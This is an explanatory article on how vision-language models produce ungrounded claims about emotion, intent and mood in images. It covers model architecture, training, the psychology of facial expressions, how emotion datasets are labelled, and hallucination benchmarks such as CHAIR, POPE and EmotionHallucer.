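# Visual hallucination in multimodal language models: ungrounded explanations of emotion, intent and mood

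## What makes a claim about an image ungrounded?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as input along with text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, to read charts and medical scans, and to explain what someone in a picture feels or intends, or what mood the scene has. The answers sometimes contain statements that the image does not support, which researchers call visual hallucinations. Most research on the problem has dealt with objects, such as a dog mentioned in the caption of a photograph that doesn't show one. Claims about emotion, intent and mood are harder to check than claims about objects, because a reader has to infer something like grief from other things, and people do not all make the same inferences.

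Suppose a photograph shows a woman on a station bench at dusk, with her back to the camera and her head lowered. A bag stands at her feet, and the platform around her is empty. Someone asks a VLM what she is feeling, and the model answers that she is grieving, citing her furrowed brow and tears. The photograph shows only the back of her head. She may well be grieving, and she may even be crying, but nothing in the photograph establishes either.

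A statement is *grounded* when identifiable content in the image supports it. Researchers often mark that content with a bounding box, a rectangle around the relevant region. They could draw a box around the bench, but not around the tears, because the image shows none. The grief is harder to judge. The woman's lowered head might support it, but is equally consistent with her reading a phone.

### From pixels to words

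Most current VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models more efficient. Vo's introductory textbook, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), describes the usual encoding method. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and converts the pixels of each patch into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models, then updates each vector using information from all the others. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens. Each token still corresponds to a place in the image, as *ConvCue* (2026) points out, although it may also carry information about the surroundings.

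The projector converts the visual tokens into vectors that the language model can accept. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team at Alibaba describes a projector that also merges every two-by-two block of visual features into a single token. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind, in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), caps an image at between 70 and 1,120 tokens, depending on the setting. (Gemma's 12-billion-parameter model is an exception to the standard design. It has no separate encoder and maps patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model with a single matrix multiplication.)

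These token budgets matter for emotion because the evidence tends to occupy a small part of the image. In *Reading What Images Imply* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026), annotators looked at more than 5,000 photographs of people and drew boxes around the visible behaviour that is evidence of an attitude. The median box covered 2.0% of the picture. If tokens are spread evenly over the image, a cue of that size gets about 22 tokens from a budget of 1,120, and one or two from a budget of 70.

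The language model receives the visual tokens together with the question, which a tokenizer has cut into text tokens: words or pieces of words. For every entry in its vocabulary, some 262,000 of them in Gemma 4, the model computes a score, or *logit*, for that entry as the next piece of text. A function known as softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

An entry whose logit is 3 higher than another's is therefore about 20 times as probable. The model takes the most probable entry, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and computes a fresh set of logits for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is a product over its tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

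p(answer | image, question) = p(y₁ | image, question) × p(y₂ | image, question, y₁) × p(y₃ | image, question, y₁, y₂) × …

Each token depends on both the image and the text the model has already produced, but the calculation doesn't record which had more influence. "Bench" and "tears" are both continuations with high scores, even though "bench" might score highly because of a dozen visual tokens and "tears" because of the model's *language prior*, its expectation of what text comes next regardless of what the image shows.

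Once "furrowed brow" appears in the answer, it becomes part of the model's input and makes "tears" a likelier continuation. If the answer opens with "She is grieving", the model generates the supporting details with that conclusion already in its input. Giving the details first does not guarantee that the conclusion is based on them. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), who study VLMs that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, point out in *Journey Before Destination* that a model's internal features may lead straight to the answer, while the written chain serves as a justification after the fact.

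### Conflict with the image, conflict with the world

Hallucination has a fairly settled definition for VLMs. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines it as generated text that is inconsistent with the visual input or with established world knowledge. Conflict with the input is a failure of *faithfulness*, as when a caption mentions peaches but the picture shows apples. Conflict with world knowledge is a failure of *factuality*, as when a model identifies a picture of the Louvre as the pyramids of Egypt. The survey divides faithfulness errors into those about objects (their type, number and position), attributes (colour, shape, posture) and whole scenes (relations and events). The woman's tears would fit easily into this scheme, but her grief would not, since it is neither an object nor an attribute that one can check in the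 image.

*EmotionHallucer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction between factuality and faithfulness to emotion. It tests factuality with statements from a psychology textbook, paired with distorted versions, and faithfulness with questions about real images, recordings, videos and written reviews. In the station platform example, "people furrow their brows only in grief" would be a factuality error, since people also furrow them when they concentrate, while "her brow is furrowed" is a faithfulness error.

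A visual hallucination is better defined as a statement about an image that the image does not support, because readers may take "inconsistent" to mean "contradicted." The photograph does not show the woman's face, so it does not contradict the furrowed brow or the tears. Those readers would have to accept both details, which seems plainly wrong. Under the better definition, a true statement can be a hallucination. If a second photographer had stood in front of the bench and recorded the tears, the model's sentence would be true of the woman but still ungrounded in the picture the model received.

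Researchers set different standards for how much support an inference needs. *OneEmo* (2026), which presents a model for emotion perception and interaction, includes a scoring prompt for a judge that grades the model's reasoning from 1 to 5 against a list of visual facts. The judge must separate observable behaviour from subjective inference and penalise fabricated observations, but it may accept inferences about inner states that do not contradict the listed facts. Under this rule, the tears would lose points but the grief might not, because the back of a head does not contradict grief, just as it does not contradict boredom or relief. Lower on the scale, the prompt does deduct points for weakly grounded inferences, so the judge still has to decide what counts as adequate grounding for a feeling.

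### Cues and interpretations

The bench, the bag and the lowered head are explicit content, which a viewer can point to in the image. Grief is an *implicit concept*, which a viewer infers from the image but cannot see in it. Intents ("she is about to leave town for good") and moods ("the scene is desolate") are also implicit concepts. Recognising the explicit content is not enough to determine the implicit concepts. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a blooming rose and a withered one, which belong to the same object category but convey opposite feelings.

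People, like models, find the implied meaning of an image harder to identify than its surface content. *InsightVision* (2025), a Chinese-language benchmark, tests the two separately. Human participants scored 98.0% on surface content and 74.0% on implied meaning. Every model also did markedly worse on implied meaning, and one small model scored 23%. The benchmark covers implied meaning in general, so its scores are weak evidence about emotion in particular. But because people scored only 74%, a model's "wrong" answer about implied meaning is less clearly wrong than a miscount of the bags in an image.

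For emotion, the most useful vocabulary comes from *VIBE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and Goldwasser, 2025), which studies short video clips of conversations. It defines a visual *cue* as something directly observable, such as a smile, a wave or laughter. It gives happiness as a counter-example, because a viewer has to infer it. An *interpretation* is the conclusion a viewer draws from the cue. In one clip, a man smiles with tears in his eyes and a slumped posture while a woman in a hospital gown pats his leg. The VLM tested on this clip correctly identified the smile but took it as a sign of joy. Viewers who take in the rest of the scene see a sad smile.

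In practice, explanations mix the two layers. Chakraborty and colleagues prompted models to describe the same kind of behaviour at different levels of inference. At the lowest level, a woman has raised eyebrows and pursed lips. At the next, she raises her eyebrows "in disapproval" and purses her lips "angrily", and at the highest she is furious, "with angry eyes". The phrase "angry eyes" is worded as an observation but includes a judgement about what she feels. Checking an explanation against the image requires first separating what such phrases describe from what they infer.

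An explanation of an emotion claims at least that certain cues are present and that they justify a certain interpretation. In *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026) likewise describe emotion understanding as gathering evidence and then drawing inferences from it, and they treat errors of perception separately from errors of psychological reasoning. (MLLMs are multimodal large language models, a broader class that may also process audio and video.) They also raise a complication that object benchmarks do not face. Two sound explanations of the same anger may cite different cues, one a raised voice and the other a frown, so no single list of correct details can serve as the answer key.

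The station photograph allows for several distinct faults:

- An *invented cue* is one that the model cites and the image does not contain, like the furrowed brow.
- A *misread cue* is in the image but gets the wrong meaning. If the model had cited the dim light as a sign of the woman's sorrow, when it is only a sign of the hour, it would have misread a real cue.
- *Excess certainty* means stating one interpretation as fact when the visible cues allow several. "She is grieving" has this fault even if one deletes the brow and the tears from the answer, because a lowered head is compatible with grief, tiredness and a phone.

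Chen, Jia and colleagues call an attitude implicit when it relies on posture, gaze, action or context and no facial expression is readable. They used a language model, GPT-5.5, to label 599 attitudes from their test photographs, and it classified 76.0% as implicit. A manual check of 200 labels agreed with the model 79.0% of the time, so the exact share is uncertain, but attitudes in ordinary pictures of people often seem to depend on evidence other than facial expressions. Chen, Jia and colleagues present their annotations as interpretations supported by visible evidence, not as verified mental states, and nobody asked the people in the photographs what their attitudes were.

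Since cues and interpretation can fail separately, a correct interpretation can rest on a false cue. Suppose the woman on the bench has just come from a funeral. A test that compares only the model's one-word answer with the truth would mark "grieving" as correct and miss the false claims about her brow and tears. Uppaal and colleagues divide a model's reasoning into perception steps, which report something from the image, and reasoning steps, which operate on what earlier steps reported. Only perception steps can be faithful or unfaithful to the image. Their examples include chains with false perception steps that end in the right answer, and a chain with accurate perception that ends in the wrong one. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports that the visual information in models' reasoning was often inaccurate when the answer was right, and that corrupting this information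 left accuracy nearly unchanged. Both papers concern general perception and reasoning tasks, so they are only suggestive for grief and joy. EmotionHallucer applies the separation to its emotion questions, counting an overlooked, misinterpreted or fabricated cue as an error "independent of the correctness of the final emotion judgment".

An invented cue is a problem even when the label is right. People ask for an explanation partly to judge whether to believe the label, and an invented cue defeats that purpose, especially for someone who relies on the description because they cannot see the picture.

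### How training shapes the answers

Developers train a VLM in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of data, usually mostly text. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training the language part of the Pro model on 27 trillion tokens of text alone, then joining it to a vision encoder and an audio encoder for another 3 trillion. The Qwen Team also started Qwen3-VL from an existing language model. They first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material, and then trained all the parts together.

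The next stage is *instruction tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to requests. For Qwen3-VL, this stage used about 1.2 million examples, a third of them without images. The last stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model generates its own answers, a rule or a judge scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that score well. The Qwen Team's reasoning stage uses tasks such as mathematics and visual puzzles, where a program can verify the solution, which it can't do for a claim that someone in an image is grieving. For open-ended questions, the team uses another model as the judge.

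A common algorithm for this stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. (Qwen3-VL uses a different one.) GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each, and asks how each answer did relative to the group. The result is the answer's *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the whole group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The full method also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

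Suppose the model gives four answers about the woman on the bench, and the reward is 1 if the answer names the emotion that annotators chose and 0 otherwise. With two hits and two misses, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With one hit and three misses, the hit gets about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal about which to prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the signal from groups with mostly hits or mostly misses. In a group of 64, the size that DeepSeekMath used, a lone hit would have an advantage of nearly 8.

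In the basic version of DeepSeekMath's method, the model receives a single reward at the end of its answer, and every token gets the same advantage. If the reward depends only on the word "grieving", training reinforces "furrowed brow" and "tears" as much as "grieving". DeepSeekMath also describes a variant that scores each step of the reasoning.

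## What can count as visual evidence for an emotion, an intent or a mood?

Training can reward "grieving" as a correct answer only if someone has already decided that it is correct. Annotators usually decide this, and their answer depends on the question researchers ask. "What does this woman feel?" and "How does this picture make you feel?" may have different answers for the same photograph, and neither answer explains why the photographer took it.

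### Six questions about one photograph

Researchers use the words "emotion", "intent" and "mood" for the answers to at least six questions:

| Question | Applied to the station photograph | What would settle it | What the photograph offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the depicted person feel? | Is she grieving? | Her own account, though people can misreport their feelings | Indirect signs, such as the lowered head |
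| What does she appear to express? | Does she look dejected? | The judgements of several observers | Her posture and the setting |
| What does a viewer feel? | Does the picture make people sad? | Reports from viewers | Anything in it that viewers react to |
| What does someone in the scene intend? | Is she leaving town? | Her own account, or what she did next | The bag and the platform |
| What did the photographer or poster intend? | Is this an advertisement or a plea for sympathy? | That person's own account | The framing, and any caption |
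| What atmosphere does the image have? | Is the scene desolate? | Descriptions from several observers | Light, colour and composition |

Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset*, distinguish what people feel from what they appear to feel. They asked annotators what they thought the people in the images were feeling, and they call the resulting labels "apparent" emotions. *High-Level Context Representation for Emotion Recognition in Images* (2023) uses the same dataset but describes the images as containing "real, felt emotions", because the people in them were not posing. But an unposed photograph still records only appearance, and the labels are strangers' guesses about what the people felt.

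Kosti and colleagues also separate the depicted person's emotion from the viewer's. An athlete who has just lost a match looks sad, but a fan of the winner may be happy to see the picture. *AICA-Bench* (2026), which combines nine image datasets, likewise distinguishes "expressed" from "evoked" emotion.

Intent divides in a similar way. The woman with the bag may be leaving or may have just arrived, and the photographer may only have wanted a picture for an article about late trains. *Deep Learning Approaches for Multimodal Intent Recognition* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of video questions in which the same action can imply different intentions, depending on the situation. A still image often leaves out the part of the situation that would show which intention is right.

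Mood belongs to the scene as a whole. In the station photograph, it comes from the dim light and the empty platform. A box around the bench would miss most of the light, and only a box around the whole platform could show that there are no other passengers. *EmoSet* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) records brightness and colourfulness as single numbers for the entire image. In *A Mixed Bag of Emotions*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that they could often change the emotion an image evokes by adjusting its colour tone and texture, without adding or removing objects. This is good evidence about viewers' reactions but somewhat weaker evidence about mood, because a person can recognise that a scene is desolate and still enjoy looking at it.

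Some reactions depend on particular parts of an image. *Stimuli-Aware Visual Emotion Analysis* (2021) describes the EmotionROI dataset, in which 15 responses per image mark the emotional regions pixel by pixel. Overlapping marks suit mood better than a single box because they can be faint and cover most of the picture.

### What a face reveals

People who see a smile and conclude that someone is happy are making a *reverse inference*, from a visible movement to the state that may have caused it. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for such inferences. Bayes' rule gives the quantities involved, here for anger and a scowl:

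P(anger | scowl) / P(no anger | scowl) = [P(anger) / P(no anger)] × [P(scowl | anger) / P(scowl | no anger)]

The first bracket is the odds of anger before anyone looks at the face. The other is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often people scowl when they are angry than when they are not. If it equals 1, the scowl is no evidence of anger.

Psychologists have measured the numerator of the likelihood ratio, how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, fairly well. Barrett and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, covering anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The average correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.31. Both figures count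 as weak evidence on the scale Barrett and colleagues use.

How often the face appears without the emotion is largely unknown, because most studies don't report it. Yet this rate strongly affects how likely the emotion is when the face appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is angry 10% of the time and scowls in 22% of those moments. If they scowl in 2% of their other moments, a scowl makes anger 55% likely. If they also scowl when concentrating or squinting, which raises that 2% to 10%, a scowl makes anger about 20% likely.

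Smiles are also unreliable evidence of emotion. Two field studies looked for the *Duchenne smile*, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth and is often taken to show genuine happiness. Only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters smiled this way in the first study, and 25 of 119 in the second. Interaction with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. Barrett and colleagues recommend calling a smile a "smile", and using "expression of happiness" only when the evidence justifies it.

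Supporters of the basic-emotion approach are more optimistic. They hold that each emotion has a core expression, and they attribute departures from it to other processes, such as social rules about what to show. Newer evidence also suggests that faces convey more than six standard expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a study across North America, Europe and Japan, analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and reports 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.

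This does not really contradict Barrett and colleagues, who never claim that facial movements are meaningless. A pattern can be real across thousands of videos and still be weak evidence about one face. The videos also record movement over time, which a photograph does not. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* used still photographs, which is closer to the VLM's task. The actors worked from detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, they portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Observers' ratings also changed when they saw the scenario along with the face. For single still images, the cautious view seems better supported.

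How much observers agree about a face depends on how researchers ask. In the studies that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, adults in developed countries matched faces to the expected emotions with moderate to strong reliability when they chose from a short list of words, but only weak to moderate reliability when they supplied their own. Culture also affects how people read faces. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea reliably read the wide-eyed, gasping face, which supposedly expresses fear, as threatening or angry. Most emotion datasets give annotators a fixed list, so some of the annotators' agreement probably comes from the list.

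### How a body changes the face

Aviezer, Trope and Todorov (2012), in *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions*, tested how well people could read reactions at moments of peak intensity, including those of tennis players who had just won or lost a point. People could tell positive situations from negative ones when they saw only the body, but not when they saw only the face. The researchers then put faces on bodies from the opposite outcome. According to Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), people tended to call the feeling negative when a winner's face was on a loser's body, and positive in the reverse case.

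The experiments assumed that winners felt good and losers felt bad, which is plausible at match point. FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, lists one successful replication and one with mixed results. The mixed one, a series of five experiments from 2026, did reproduce the effect on judgements of positive and negative.

Viewers in the original study also saw positive or negative emotion in the face, even though the face alone did not distinguish the two. Psychologists call this illusory facial affect. It complicates the use of human explanations as reference answers. An annotator may sincerely cite a player's "joyful expression" when the judgment came entirely from the clenched fists, and a model that learns from such explanations will learn to cite the face too.

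Peng, Kafkas and Lander (2026), in *Faces and bodies in emotion recognition*, conclude from their review that observers give more weight to whichever cue is clearer and better at separating the possible emotions, so the body does not always outweigh the face. Visible tears, for example, reduce the influence of posture and scene. A VLM that adds tears to the woman on the bench has therefore invented one of the few details that would have made sadness a fairly safe inference.

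### How datasets settle on a correct answer

The EMOTIC dataset contains 23,571 images and 34,320 annotated people, to whom annotators could assign any of 26 emotion categories. More than a quarter of the people have partly hidden or very low-resolution faces, so annotators often had to rely on posture and setting. Kosti and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the annotations and scored them by average precision, which is higher when a network ranks the correct images above the others. The best average was 23.9 out of 100 for networks given only the person's body and 27.4 for networks also given the whole image. For sadness, the score rose from 8.1 to 19.7. These gains show that the setting helps predict annotators' guesses, which may differ from what the people felt.

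The annotators' guesses differed considerably. Kosti and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Five people annotated each image in the validation set, and just over half of those images had a kappa above 0.30. Only three people annotated each test image. Each training image had one annotator, so for 70% of the dataset, the emotion treated as correct is one stranger's opinion.

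Peng, Chen and colleagues found that people react differently to the same image, and that one person may have several reactions to it. Their dataset, Emotion6, has 1,980 images, each labeled by 15 people, and records the distribution of reactions instead of a single label. If an image makes nine people sad and six fearful, the correct answer in Emotion6 is that nine-to-six split.

EmoSet has 118,102 images with human-checked labels for eight emotions, along with six attributes that might help explain the emotion: brightness, colourfulness, scene type, object class, facial expression and human action. These attributes tell us more about possible visual cues than an emotion label alone, but they don't identify which cue caused the reaction. The facial expression attribute is also partly an interpretation. A neural network proposed labels such as "happy" or "sad" for the largest face in the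 picture, and annotators confirmed or rejected them.

For intent, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Intentonomy*, labelled some 14,000 photographs with 28 categories from a social psychology taxonomy. The categories cover motives for posting a picture on social media, and fall under headings such as "virtue" and "openness to experience". Zhao and colleagues describe the labels as "human-perceived" intentions, meaning that annotators inferred them. *Multi-Grained Compositional Visual Clue Learning for Image Intent Recognition* (2025) notes that the photographs came from the photo-sharing website Unsplash and that one image can have several labels. A high score on Intentonomy is evidence that a model can guess why someone might post the station photograph, but not that it can tell whether the woman means to board a train.

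### What a majority vote removes

*Building a Large Scale Dataset for Image Emotion Recognition* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2016) introduced the widely used FI dataset of Flickr and Instagram images. The researchers searched for eight emotion words and submitted 90,000 of the results to paid workers. Five workers answered a question about each image, such as "Do you feel anger seeing this image?", and the researchers kept the image if at least three answered yes. Of the 90,000 images, 23,308 (25.9%) passed. The pass rate was 48.9% for contentment, 11.5% for anger and 7.9% for fear.

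Much of this loss may be pictures that a filter ought to remove, since a search for "anger" returns many that make nobody angry. But a vote also removes pictures that people disagree about. If a picture angers half of the people who see it and the workers answer independently, it has a 50% chance of passing the FI vote. It has only about a 5.5% chance of passing the vote for EmoSet, where Yang and colleagues required more than seven yeses out of ten. For a picture that angers 90% of people, the chances would be about 99% and 93%.

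Accuracy measured on FI applies only to images that passed the vote, including the 58.3% that You, Luo and colleagues report for their best network on the test images. These images are also poorly suited to detecting overconfidence, because a model that always states one emotion as fact will lose little on pictures that most people react to in the same way. Ambiguous pictures, like the one of the woman on the bench, are the most likely to be missing.

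The surviving labels don't show how much the workers disagreed. An image that passed by three votes to two gets the same label as one that passed unanimously. The workers also did not say whether they felt anything else. A picture that passed the vote for awe might have passed one for excitement too, but a model that answers "excitement" will get no credit.

The researchers also filtered the annotators. Candidates for EmoSet had to agree with at least 85% of the labels on a sample of FI images. Candidates for FI had to match at least half of the labels on a sample from ArtPhoto, whose labels came from the owners of the photographs. So the workers who reported what they *felt* had first shown that they could guess the emotion an image's owner had assigned to it. This may have screened out careless workers, but it probably also screened out careful people with unusual reactions and made the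 remaining annotators agree more than the public would.

### Telling the three failures apart

An invented cue, a misread cue and excess certainty each require a different check.

A checker can spot an invented cue without any knowledge of psychology. The woman's furrowed brow, for example, must be invented because the image shows only the back of her head. Phrases like "slumped in despair" take slightly longer to check, because the checker must first separate the cue, the slump, from the emotion inferred from it.

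To identify a misread cue, the checker needs at least a rough idea of the likelihood ratio. For the dim light and grief the ratio is about 1, since dusk arrives at the same time whether or not she is grieving. Yet the same light is good evidence that the scene is desolate. Her turned back could also mislead a model, since it might suggest that she is shutting people out but may only show where the photographer was standing. Whether someone has misread a cue therefore depends on which of the six questions they are answering.

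To detect excess certainty, a checker needs the full distribution of observers' answers. Suppose 15 people look at the photograph, and seven say the woman seems sad, five say she seems tired and three say she is looking at something in her lap. "She may be sad or tired" fits these answers reasonably well, but "She is grieving" goes far beyond what they justify, even though sadness is the most common answer. Checking against only the majority label wouldn't distinguish the two sentences, except perhaps by giving the first a lower score for hedging.

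### Can an image support a claim about a mental state?

A sceptic might reply that no image can ground any claim about what someone feels. Some of the best evidence for this argument comes from Barrett and colleagues, who found no objective measure that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another, even in the laboratory. During anger, for instance, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. If we cannot tell that a person is angry even with electrodes attached to her, the sceptic would say, we cannot tell that she is grieving from a photograph of the back of her head. On this view, every sentence a VLM writes about a person's feelings is a hallucination.

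An interpretation is grounded if the image supports it, even if the image can't verify it. A cue supports an interpretation if it is in the image and is more probable under that interpretation than under the alternatives. In a photograph of a woman with her head lowered, the lowered head plausibly supports sadness over triumph, though it barely distinguishes sadness from tiredness. A sceptic who requires verification has to treat "she looks dejected" and "she looks triumphant" as equally ungrounded. That seems wrong, since nearly anyone shown the photograph would accept the first more readily than the second.

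The sceptic is right to object when a model states "she is grieving" as fact, because nothing in the photograph could settle whether she is. The objection is much weaker against claims about how she looks, how viewers react or what mood the scene has, because researchers can check those by asking people.

A harder version of the objection is that nobody has measured most of the likelihood ratios these judgements need, so people fill them in from common belief, which may be wrong. Barrett and colleagues point out that the links between faces and emotions in experiments all reflect some kind of human consensus. If most annotators share a stereotype about what grief looks like, a model that repeats the stereotype will appear well grounded. The Trobriand Islanders' reading of the gasping face suggests that a different group of annotators could produce different reference labels. An image can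 support an interpretation only together with assumptions about how people behave, and a dataset's labels contain the assumptions of its annotators.

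## How are unsupported emotional claims counted?

The first tests of visual hallucination counted objects because annotators usually agree on whether a photograph contains a bench, even if they have different assumptions about grief. Later tests for emotion either copied this format or were meant to fix its flaws.

### Object tests

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has one version for objects and one for sentences:

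CHAIRᵢ = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences with an invented object / all sentences

A program looks up each word of a caption in a list of synonyms, which maps "player" to "person", for example. It keeps the words that match one of 80 object types in MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, and checks whether annotators outlined those objects in the image or mentioned them in their own captions. In one case, a model describes a woman on a cell phone as sitting on a bench that isn't there. The bench is one of three objects in the caption, so CHAIRᵢ is 0.33 and CHAIRₛ is 1. CIDEr, a common measure of how closely a caption resembles human ones, was higher for this caption (0.87) than for another model's correct caption (0.54).

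Suppose a model gives this answer about the station photograph: "The woman on the bench is grieving. Her brow is furrowed, and there are tears on her face." The answer mentions two of the 80 object types, a person and a bench, and the photograph shows both. Both CHAIR rates are therefore 0, the best possible score, even though both facial cues are invented and the conclusion is overconfident. Brows and tears are not on the list of object types. Researchers could add them, but annotators would then have to record the state of every visible face, and the annotations would still have no entry for checking the claim of grief.

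CHAIR also depends on how much a model writes. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked five models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. With the second prompt, mPLUG-Owl's captions became nearly three times as long, and its CHAIRₛ rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. LLaVA's rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, and some models changed places in the ranking.

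Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a bench in the image?" Half the questions are about objects in the image. The other half are about absent objects, which the researchers pick in three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image. For the station photograph, a train would be a good choice for the third method.

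Half of the correct answers in POPE are "no", so it revealed a tendency to answer "yes" that captions had not shown. On the random questions, LLaVA answered "yes" 95% of the time and was right 54.4% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 68.7%. A program that answered "yes" to everything would score 66.7%, with 50% precision and 100% recall.

A model could get full marks on the station photograph by answering the bench and train questions correctly, without anyone reading its explanation. A tester could add "Are there tears on the woman's face?", but such questions cover only the cues the tester thinks of in advance. The model might also answer "no" and still mention tears when asked what she is feeling, because by then its input may already include "She is grieving." Nobody can answer "Is she grieving?" from the photograph alone.

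Even the object labels are unreliable. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, re-annotated POPE's images, and correcting the errors noticeably changed the ranking of models. *DASH* (2025), which proposes a harder object test, reports that most models make few false positives on POPE. Researchers continue to use both tests, partly because they allow comparison with earlier work. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens*, from November 2026, reports average POPE F1 scores of 87.7% and 85.6% for its method on two older models. Such scores on an object test are very weak evidence of how a model explains an emotion such as grief.

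### Pairs of true and falsified statements

Xing and colleagues kept the yes/no format for EmotionHallucer but changed the scoring. Its 2,742 questions come in pairs, each made up of a "basic" question that contains a true statement and a partner that contains a falsified version of it. A model gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the true statement and rejects the falsified one, so a model that always answers "yes" scores zero.

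Only 300 of the questions are about still images. They use 150 photographs from Twitter posts, and many of the photographs show several people with different expressions. Annotators often falsified a description by attributing an emotion to the wrong person or exaggerating it. In one photograph, everyone is smiling except a man in a red tie, and the falsified statement is that he has a happy expression. Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes text, images, audio and video, initially accepted it. Elsewhere in the test, annotators changed "slightly annoyed" to "very annoyed", or changed a cue but not the emotion. A second annotator reviewed every question, and a pair of questions entered the test only if both annotators agreed.

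The 2025 version of the paper covers 38 models, some of which accept only text. Xing and colleagues report that the ICLR 2026 version covers 41 and has the same main findings: emotion hallucination is widespread, closed models do better than open ones, and models handle textbook psychology better than real images, recordings and videos. The scores below are from the 2025 version.

On the full test, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 52.81% of basic questions and 63.46% of falsified ones correctly, but solved only 18.65% of the pairs. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 69.41% and 68.15% and solved 45.06% of the pairs. Random guessing would get half of each type of question right and solve ½ × ½ = 25% of the pairs, so Qwen2.5-Omni did worse than chance on pairs even though it beat chance on both types of question.

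This is possible because a model that gives the same answer to both questions in a pair always gets exactly one of them right. If *a* is the average accuracy on single questions and *p* is the share of pairs solved, then

share of pairs with the same answer twice = 2 × (a − p)

The coin gives the same answer to both statements in a pair 2 × (50 − 25) = 50% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Flash does so about 47% of the time, and Qwen2.5-Omni about 79%, so when annotators changed a statement to make it false, Qwen2.5-Omni's answer usually stayed the same. Any model that gets at least half of the single questions right but solves fewer than 25% of the pairs must be repeating its answer more often than the coin does. Its low pair score is therefore a sign of answering bias, not of worse-than-chance knowledge of emotion.

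Xing and colleagues also measure bias directly, by subtracting the correct share of "yes" answers from the model's share. This figure can hide strong biases on each kind of input when it is calculated for the whole test. Qwen2.5-Omni's result is almost neutral, at −0.05, because it answered "no" to about 99% of the questions about audio and "yes" to about 90% of those about written reviews, and these opposite biases largely cancel out in the average.

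The results for still images are the most relevant here. The last column of the table applies the formula above.

| Model | Basic (%) | Falsified (%) | Both right (%) | Same answer twice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.0 | 70.0 | 56.7 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.3 | 64.0 | 54.0 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 64.0 | 77.3 | 50.0 | 41 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 74.7 | 64.7 | 46.7 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 48.0 | 70.7 | 32.7 | 53 |
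| Emotion-LLaMA | 80.0 | 15.3 | 14.0 | 67 |
| Mistral-small3.1 | 10.7 | 98.0 | 9.3 | 90 |

With 150 pairs, each score in the "both right" column has a margin of error of up to about eight percentage points, so the order of the top three models is uncertain. The gap between them and Emotion-LLaMA is much too large to be chance. Despite being trained specifically on emotional material, Emotion-LLaMA accepts nearly any emotional description, true or false. It also solved only 10.7% of the pairs about short videos, although it does very well at naming the emotions in the dataset those videos come from, so a model that labels emotions well can evidently still fail to recognise a bad explanation.

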